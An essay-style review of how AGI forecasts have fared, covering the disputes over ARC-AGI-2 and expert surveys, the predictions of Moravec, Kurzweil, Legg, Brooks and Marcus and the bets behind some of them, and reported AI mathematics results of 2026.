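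Most of the argument was about ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that people find easy. The author listed seven OpenAI models that had scored 0.0 per cent. A reader objected that two of them had scores of 0.8 and 1.5 per cent on the current leaderboard, and that the author had left out the better reasoning models. Another reader noted that scores had risen from 0.8 to 4 per cent in about a year, which is more than two doublings. The author replied that someone who eats one sandwich on Monday and two on Tuesday has also outpaced Moore's law.

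A more serious objection was that the designers of such a test choose puzzles that current models fail, so a score near zero at release is guaranteed and is little evidence of the rate of progress. The author asked why the timing should matter if the models had general intelligence, since a person needs no preparation to solve the puzzles. Both points are sound. The low scores were evidence that the models of April 2025 lacked something people have, but not that they would continue to lack it. By the end of that year, GPT-5.2 scored over 50 per cent.

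The author had treated the puzzles only as a sign of progress towards AGI, not as a test for it, so the prediction for 2030 still stood. Readers offered METR's graph as better evidence. The author compared it to AlphaGo's rating at Go, which had also climbed steeply without bringing AGI closer. Both sides accepted the graph's numbers but disagreed about whether getting better at long programming tasks is progress towards general intelligence, a question that more points on the graph could not settle.

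Expert opinion did not settle the debate either. The post cited surveys in which most experts put AGI much further off than 2030. Later on the forum, a sceptic said that the 69-year gap made the AI Impacts survey doubtful, and also that people should doubt all AGI forecasting. Another member objected that anyone who thinks no good survey exists should stop telling people that the real experts disagree with them. The objection is fair, and it applies equally to believers who quote the surveys when the forecast dates move closer.

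### Why the two sides still disagree

Fisher and Severini argue that the disagreement is more about history than about computers. They divide the participants into "transformationalists", who think AGI is coming and will change society profoundly, and sceptics. Strong transformationalists such as Kurzweil think this change is inevitable, while weak ones such as Bostrom think it is likely. Weak sceptics see a different trend in the same history, and strong sceptics doubt that anyone can forecast technology so far ahead.

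On this account, they disagree about whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead people can sensibly predict, and whether technology as a whole grows exponentially, steadily or at a slowing rate. Fisher and Severini trace the belief in exponential growth to well before Moore's law. In the 1900s the historian Henry Adams extended the pattern of growth in coal production to human thought, and expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025.

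Sceptics' forecasts from curves have been no more accurate. Theodore Modis, whose data Kurzweil used, maintained that such trends are S-curves. In 2005 he used one to predict that internet use would level off at about 72 per cent of the population, but in the United States it later passed 90 per cent. Kurzweil replied that he and Modis disagreed only about how soon the curves would flatten, a question nobody in the 2008 MetaFilter thread could settle from early data.

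This explains the disagreement about the Singularity better than the one about the next ten years. Someone who rejects every law of history can still ask whether the time horizon will double again by the summer, and change their mind if it does. The AI Impacts respondents changed their forecasts between 2022 and 2023 because they had seen a new kind of program, not because they had revised their philosophy of history.

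In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down what guests had said about AI in 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, from 2018 to 2026, into conclusions and the premises behind them. They compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about whether AI threatens human existence and identified the source of each disagreement.

| Kind of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
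|---|---|---|
| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Causes | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |

The guests disagreed about what AI would do next and about cause and effect, but rarely about what AI could do at the time. Ten of the optimists argued that there was no credible near-term path to superintelligence, so for them AGI scepticism was a reason not to worry. However, the study is about risk, and a guest could expect AGI next year and still be an optimist. Podcast guests are also unusually well informed, and their agreement about the facts does not extend to the public.

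People who follow AI closely often say that doubters are judging it by outdated or free tools. Polling gives this some support. In YouGov's 2026 poll, 26 per cent of respondents never used AI and another 17 per cent used it less than once a month, while 18 per cent used it daily. Bryson Gillette tested respondents' knowledge of what AI could already do, and 86 per cent of high scorers expected somebody to develop expert-level AI, compared with 59 per cent of low scorers. That gap is partly a product of the test, because people who credit AI with more abilities tend to get more of the answers right. When people rated their own knowledge instead, 71 per cent of those who claimed advanced or expert knowledge expected expert-level AI, compared with 78 per cent of those who claimed a working knowledge. Outdated tools also can't explain the doubts of Sutskever or LeCun, who build new AI systems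 themselves.

In October 2025 the journalist Will Douglas Heaven argued in MIT Technology Review that belief in AGI works like a conspiracy theory, because its central idea is too vague to refute, its dates can move whenever they pass, and its followers think they have seen a truth that others are missing. A related complaint had appeared in the Effective Altruism Forum post, which described a closed circle of people encouraging one another to predict shorter and shorter timelines.

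The charge of vagueness is partly right, as the AIMS answers suggest. It applies to any forecaster who changes the definition once the date arrives, but not to a forecast with a date and a test, such as the Forecasting Research Institute's. Like the older comparison to religion, the charge does not show that the belief is false. Believers in a prophecy that keeps failing also have to postpone it, whereas the researchers moved their predicted dates earlier between 2022 and 2023.

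Mutual encouragement among experts could also explain their rising expectations, if only the experts' expectations had risen. In the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the institute asked the same people how much AI would affect society by 2040, on a ten-point scale where electricity rates 8 and agriculture 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The average among superforecasters, whose reputation depends on being right about many subjects, rose nearly twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average rose only from 7.18 to 7.25.

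## How the predictions of both sides turned out

Moravec predicted that machines costing about $1,000 would reach 10¹⁴ operations a second, his estimate for the human brain, in the 2020s. In January 2025 Nvidia began selling a graphics card for video games, the GeForce RTX 5090, at a list price of $1,999. Its top speed is 1.05 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. American prices had nearly doubled since 1998, so the card cost about $1,000 in 1998 dollars.

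This comparison slightly favours Moravec, because the card needs a computer around it and programs seldom reach its top speed. Correcting for both might take two more doublings, or three years at 18 months each, which would still put the date within the decade. His prediction was much less accurate for memory. He had estimated the brain's memory at 100 million megabytes, and the card has about a three-thousandth of that.

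Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs 10¹⁶ operations a second. He expected supercomputers to reach that speed by about 2010, and Japan's K computer did so in 2011. He expected personal computers to reach it by about 2020, but the graphics card of 2025 runs at only a hundredth of that speed. If speed doubled every two years, personal computers would need another thirteen years to reach it.

Moravec was also right that learning would replace hand-tuning, but he underestimated how much computation training would need. He had suggested training on machines perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the one that runs the program. GPT-4's training used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A machine performing 10¹⁴ FLOP per second would need about 6,300 years to do that much computation, and one a thousand times as fast would need more than six years.

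In *Robot* (1999), Hans Moravec forecast robots with minds like a lizard's by 2010, a mouse's by 2020, a monkey's by 2030 and a person's by 2040. He did not foresee what the programs would learn from, or in what order their abilities would come. Networks learned from text that people had put on the Web, and were proving famous theorems while household robots still could not climb stairs. Nobody could have predicted from hardware trends that enough text would exist, or that learning to predict it would teach a network to reason.

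### Shane Legg's date

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, has given roughly the same date for human-level AI since 1999. Al Fin's *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI* quotes his 2009 version, which put it around 2025 to 2028, with a 90 per cent chance of it falling between 2018 and 2036. Legg began with hardware, expecting computers of 10¹⁸ FLOP per second to be commonplace by 2020. That was too early, since no supercomputer passed that speed until 2022. But he concluded that computing power was probably no longer the obstacle, and that the main question was whether people could find the right algorithms.

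Legg did not expect neuroscientists to supply the algorithms soon. He guessed that within ten years machine learning would produce something that could do the cortex's job in an AGI. Al Fin called this "algorithm mindset" a curse, arguing that human intelligence is not algorithmic, so engineers would have no template to work from. Legg was closer to the truth. The transformer was not among the methods he listed, but it came out of machine learning in 2017, before anyone had settled how the cortex works.

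At the end of 2011 Legg left his forecast unchanged and described it as a log-normal distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail of late dates. Its most likely year was 2025 and its mean 2028. For such a curve,

median wait = (mean wait² × most likely wait)^(1/3).

Counting from the end of 2009, Legg's forecast has a mean wait of 18 years and a most likely wait of 15, so the median is 16.9 years, near the end of 2026. If AGI does not exist by then, that will be only weak evidence against his forecast, which gave that outcome about a 50% chance. He also predicted an "impressive proto-AGI" by the end of 2019, a system that had learned basic vision, hearing, movement and language. DeepMind's Gato came closest in 2022. It could caption pictures, chat and move a robot arm, but it could not hear.

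In December 2025, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, Legg saw a 50 per cent chance of an agent by 2028 that could do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. He put full AGI, which would include feats such as new scientific theories, three to six years later. Inc. Russia reports that he raised the 50 per cent to 65 in November 2026, after a run of results in mathematics and physics. His forecast has been unusually steady over the years, but its target may have moved a little. In 2011 he called "human level" a vague term, and minimal AGI is an easier reading of it than full AGI.

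### Kurzweil's date and his bet

Kurzweil has kept to his forecast of 2029 for AGI, saying in April 2026 that the definition might be vague but that AGI would certainly arrive by then at the latest (이, 2026, *2032년 이후 노화로 죽지 않는 시대 온다…AI로 수명 되돌려*). In 2016 he also expected that, from about 2029, medical progress would add at least a year to people's remaining life expectancy every year, but he has since moved that date to 2032.

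Others can hold Kurzweil to one forecast, his bet with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor. In *Bet 1*, Kapor and Kurzweil (2002) staked $20,000 for charity on whether a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. In the test, a computer tries to pass for a person in a text conversation. Kapor bet that no machine would pass by then, arguing that a computer lacks the bodily experience people draw on when they talk. *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) sets the rules. Three judges each interview the computer and three people for two hours apiece. To pass, the computer must convince at least two judges that it is human and rank level with or above at least two of the people.

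Nobody had held that test by December 2026. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen found that people took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time, but their conversations lasted five minutes, and a two-hour interview gives a judge far more chances to catch a mistake. Barnett (2020), in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, put the question to the forecasting site Metaculus, where users gave Kurzweil an 85 per cent chance of winning in October 2025. When some people announced in 2014 that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed a Turing test, Kurzweil rejected the claim and posted a transcript to show why, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014).

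Kurzweil has graded himself more leniently elsewhere. Early in 2010 he counted 108 predictions for 2009 and called 94 per cent of them correct or essentially correct. By October, in *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he counted 147 and put the share at 86 per cent. He marked a prediction of displays that project images onto the eye as correct because some existed and he had not said they would be common. In 2005 he had told an audience that computers would disappear by 2010, with images written directly onto the retina. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* argued that if he meant only that small devices would spread, many were already on sale when he said it. It also argued that most of his predictions had enough loopholes to "border on the unfalsifiable".

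A forecaster who marks his own predictions this way is almost certain to score well, so the 86 per cent is not evidence that his 2029 date is sound. This criticism applies much less to the wager, because he agreed to its rules in advance.

### The optimists who gave shorter dates

Forecasters who put AGI only a few years off have a poor record.

| Forecast | Made in | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Voss: AGI in less than ten years | 2006 | Did not happen |
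| Goertzel: powerful AGI quite possible by 2020 | 2007 | Did not happen |
| Hinton: AI better than radiologists within five years | 2016 | Radiologists still in demand |
| Musk: AI smarter than any person by the end of 2025 | 2024 | Did not happen |
| Aidan McLau: 60 per cent chance that an OpenAI reasoning model solves a Millennium Prize problem in 2025 | 2024 | OpenAI solved one eight months late |

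Elon Musk based his forecast purely on hardware growth, saying that the computing devoted to AI was growing tenfold every six to nine months and that the curve looked "insane". Marcus bet against him in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*, and another investor offered to raise the stake to $10 million. The forum post *2025 in AI predictions* rated Musk's forecast mostly false, but noted that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to assess.

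AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) also marks Musk and Hinton as wrong, along with forecasts by Dario Amodei and Sam Altman about code and office agents in 2025. It counts one success in five settled forecasts. The site picks the loudest claims, which are likely to be among the worst, and some of the forecasts it marks wrong may still come true later. Even so, the wrong forecasts all err in the same direction. Goertzel (2026) did better with a modest claim in *Nine Predictions for AI in 2026, from the Father of AGI*, where he expected AI to contribute that year to long-standing open problems, possibly including the Millennium problems.

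### Brooks marks his own work

On 1 January 2018 Rodney Brooks published dated predictions about cars, robots and spaceflight, and promised to score them every year until 2050. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) found that they had held up well and that overall he had been slightly too optimistic. His record on physical machines is good. He had predicted that before 2028 no robot would help old people with several tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, and driverless taxis would not serve 50 of the 100 biggest American cities. In mid-2026, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he declared both predictions correct ahead of the deadline. Waymo had served five major cities in 2025 and planned ten for 2026, and he knew of no reliable demonstration of even one of the care tasks.

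Most of Brooks's predictions have the form "no earlier than", so they can fail only if engineers are quicker than he expects. A pessimist who made only predictions of this kind would be right about anything that never happens. Brooks does mark himself as too optimistic when progress is slower than he had hoped, but a count of correct predictions would not show this.

Brooks is also strict about other people's successes. He uses the label "hemming and hawing" when something seems to have arrived early but isn't what its makers promised. His main example is Waymo's cars, because people advise them remotely. In a Hacker News thread, *2026 Predictions Scorecard*, posted by calvinfo, a reader called bhelkey accused him of "rules lawyering", since in 2024 Waymo's cars drove about 10,000 miles for each time the automatic system was switched off. That figure doesn't count requests for remote advice.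 During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, so many cars requested advice at once that they blocked junctions. Brooks agreed to count cars with remote helpers towards his fifty-city prediction, which still looked likely to hold.

His one successful prediction about AI research is doubtful. He had predicted that the next big thing "beyond deep learning" would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and he counts language models as that thing, though he admits he did not foresee this. But language models are deep learning, as his own explanation of how they work makes clear. By the strict standard he applies to Waymo, the prediction had not yet come true by 2026. His predictions closest to AGI are still open. He does not expect an AI with a continuous existence at the level of a mouse before 2030, or a robot that seems as intelligent as a dog before 2048.

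### Marcus's bets

In 2022 Marcus offered Musk a bet that AGI would not exist by the end of 2029. Marcus and Wadhwa (2022) described five tests, of which a machine would have to pass three:

- understanding a film,
- understanding a novel,
- cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen,
- writing 10,000 lines of reliable code from a plain description, and
- turning arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

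Other people raised the stakes to $500,000, but Musk did not accept.

Miles Brundage, who had advised OpenAI on its readiness for AGI, did take a bet with Marcus. Marcus and Brundage's *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks, without the kitchen one. If AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity, and otherwise Brundage will give $20,000. At those odds, Brundage's side is worth taking only for someone more than about 91 per cent confident that AI will do eight.

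Six of the tasks are ones an ordinary adult or an expert could do, such as following a film's plot or writing a legal brief without invented cases. The other four are a Pulitzer-calibre book, an Oscar-calibre screenplay, a Nobel-calibre discovery and the conversion of proofs. To reach eight, AI must do at least two of those four. By late 2026 it was well advanced on proofs, and Brundage can argue that the year's mathematics includes the discovery. Writing looks much less promising, and thezvi writes in *AI #196* that AIs are still remarkably bad at it. Brundage may therefore need all six easier tasks when the bet is judged in a year, and he could lose over the word "reliably" in the coding test.

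Marcus was right that Musk's prediction for 2025 would fail, and he may be right about 2027. His 2022 claim that deep learning was hitting a wall was wrong, but the bets don't depend on that claim.

### A 2.3 per cent chance

Professional forecasters on the cautious side underestimated how soon AI would excel at competition mathematics. Williams recounts that in a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school pupils. AI specialists in the tournament gave 8.6 per cent. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think reached that standard in July 2025, scoring 35 points out of 42.

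Events with a 2.3 per cent chance happen about once in 43 times, so one such outcome doesn't prove that the forecasters were careless. But a guess of 50 per cent would have given the outcome 22 times as much probability. A good general record evidently did little to prevent errors about a trend that was moving faster than usual.

A year earlier Daniel Kokotajlo, then known mainly on LessWrong, had written a story about how AI would develop up to 2026. Williams thinks it has held up surprisingly well. Before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo described the spread of chatbots, models that reason step by step, training runs costing $100 million and American controls on chip exports. He also expected propaganda and censorship to split the internet into rival territories, which has happened far less. He gave no probabilities, so nobody can score the story against the tournament. Readers also remember it because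 it proved accurate, and have forgotten the scenarios that did not. It is still good evidence that in 2021 a person could foresee the direction of AI over the next five years by taking scaling seriously.

### What AI proved in 2026

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium problem for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million. The solution shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to a Live Science article from that month, *Why would you ruin your career?*.

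On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. The proof was 17.4 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. Inc. Russia reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT completed a series of independent checks within a week. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof to 76,000 lines. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) lists other results from the same ten days, including conjectures that a 16-year-old solved with an AI system run from her laptop.

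These proofs refute the claim that a network trained on text can only rearrange what people have already written, since nobody had written them before. They also count against Yudkowsky's parable of artificial addition, which presents training a neural network without understanding the result as a foolish substitute for insight. Allen and Greaves thought it unlikely that anyone would build human-level software from scratch by 2045. They may still be right about the full range of human ability, but developers needed no theory of the brain to build machines that can do some of the hardest reasoning people do.

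The role of Lean partly supports Marcus, because Lean is a system of explicit symbols and rules of the kind he said networks would need. Lean also lets models check their work quickly and definitively, which is not possible in most other work. A chemist, for example, has to run an experiment. In November, researchers working with GPT-6 Astra made two proposals in fundamental physics, one on quantum gravity and one on the Standard Model of particles. Neither proposal can be checked the way Lean checks a proof, and physicists are still arguing about both. VentureBeat also points out that people chose the problems and supplied the first strategies. The old doubts about dependable work, physical skill and machine consciousness remain unchanged.

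### Whether AGI has arrived

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared that AGI had arrived (Benzinga, *Jensen Huang Says AGI Has Arrived*, 2026), and Altman said the release had begun the age of AGI. In *The AGI Inquisition*, Monroe (2026) called AGI a marketing term and blamed the enthusiasm on desperation, as war and local opposition to data centres threatened the industry's supplies. He also complained that believers treat a request for evidence as heresy. It is reasonable to ask for evidence, particularly from someone who sells the chips, but Monroe names no task that the model fails, and Huang's and Altman's motives don't determine what it can do.

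The answer depends on the definition.

| Definition | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Nearly all the intellectual work people can do | Not met. OpenAI's agents failed about half of its research tasks that take people two to four hours |
| Legg's minimal AGI: passes every typical cognitive task, and teams searching for months find no weak point | No system has passed |
| Eight of Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks | Not yet judged |
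| AI that replaces people at an AI laboratory's coding | Not met. Kokotajlo's forecast is 2028 |
| Learns from as few examples as a person | Not met |

Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, found an example of a prediction made without a definition. The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026* ends its predictions for the next twelve months with "AGI 2027". Benaich marks his own predictions every year, and gave himself two right, five partly right and three wrong for the year before, but nobody will be able to mark this one because the report does not define AGI.

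The last row of the table comes from *At least an equal level of data efficiency*, by a sceptic on the Effective Altruism Forum. A reader objected that a machine could automate all human labour while learning less efficiently than people. The sceptic doubted it, because novel situations come up all the time and self-driving cars still handle them badly. That argument is about what automation requires. Using data efficiency to define AGI has an odd result, because a machine that did every desk job in the world after reading far more than any person could would not count as AGI.

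### People who changed their minds

Douglas Hofstadter, one of the doubters in IEEE Spectrum's 2008 issue, said in a 2023 interview that some of his core beliefs were collapsing. He had thought that deep thinking needed loops, in which a mind's activity feeds back into itself, but language models were doing something like deep thinking with signals that pass through the network in one direction. He said he found this frightening.

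Geoffrey Hinton spent his career on neural networks but thought that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more. He abandoned that estimate in 2023, when he left Google. One reason was that copies of a digital model can each learn something different and then share it by combining their weights, which brains can't do. The other was that GPT-4 seemed to hold far more knowledge than any person, with perhaps a hundredth as many connections as a human brain, so its learning method might be better than the brain's. If he is right, estimates based on the brain could be much too high for the computing power that some abilities need.

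Scott Aaronson guessed in 2008 that human-level AI would take many more centuries or millennia. He worked on AI safety at OpenAI for two years from 2022. thezvi summarises Aaronson's reaction to the proofs of November 2026 as the same astonished expletive four times.

Fewer people have moved to later dates, and usually by a few years. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* describes forecasters who brought their dates forward when the first reasoning models appeared and pushed them back later in 2025. They did so because they had come to doubt that skill at checkable problems would spread to other work, and because models still could not learn on the job as a new employee does. Kokotajlo was one of them. His scenario *AI 2027* had put automated coding in 2027, but by the end of 2025 he and his colleagues expected it in about 2030. By April 2026 he had moved his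 estimate to 2028.
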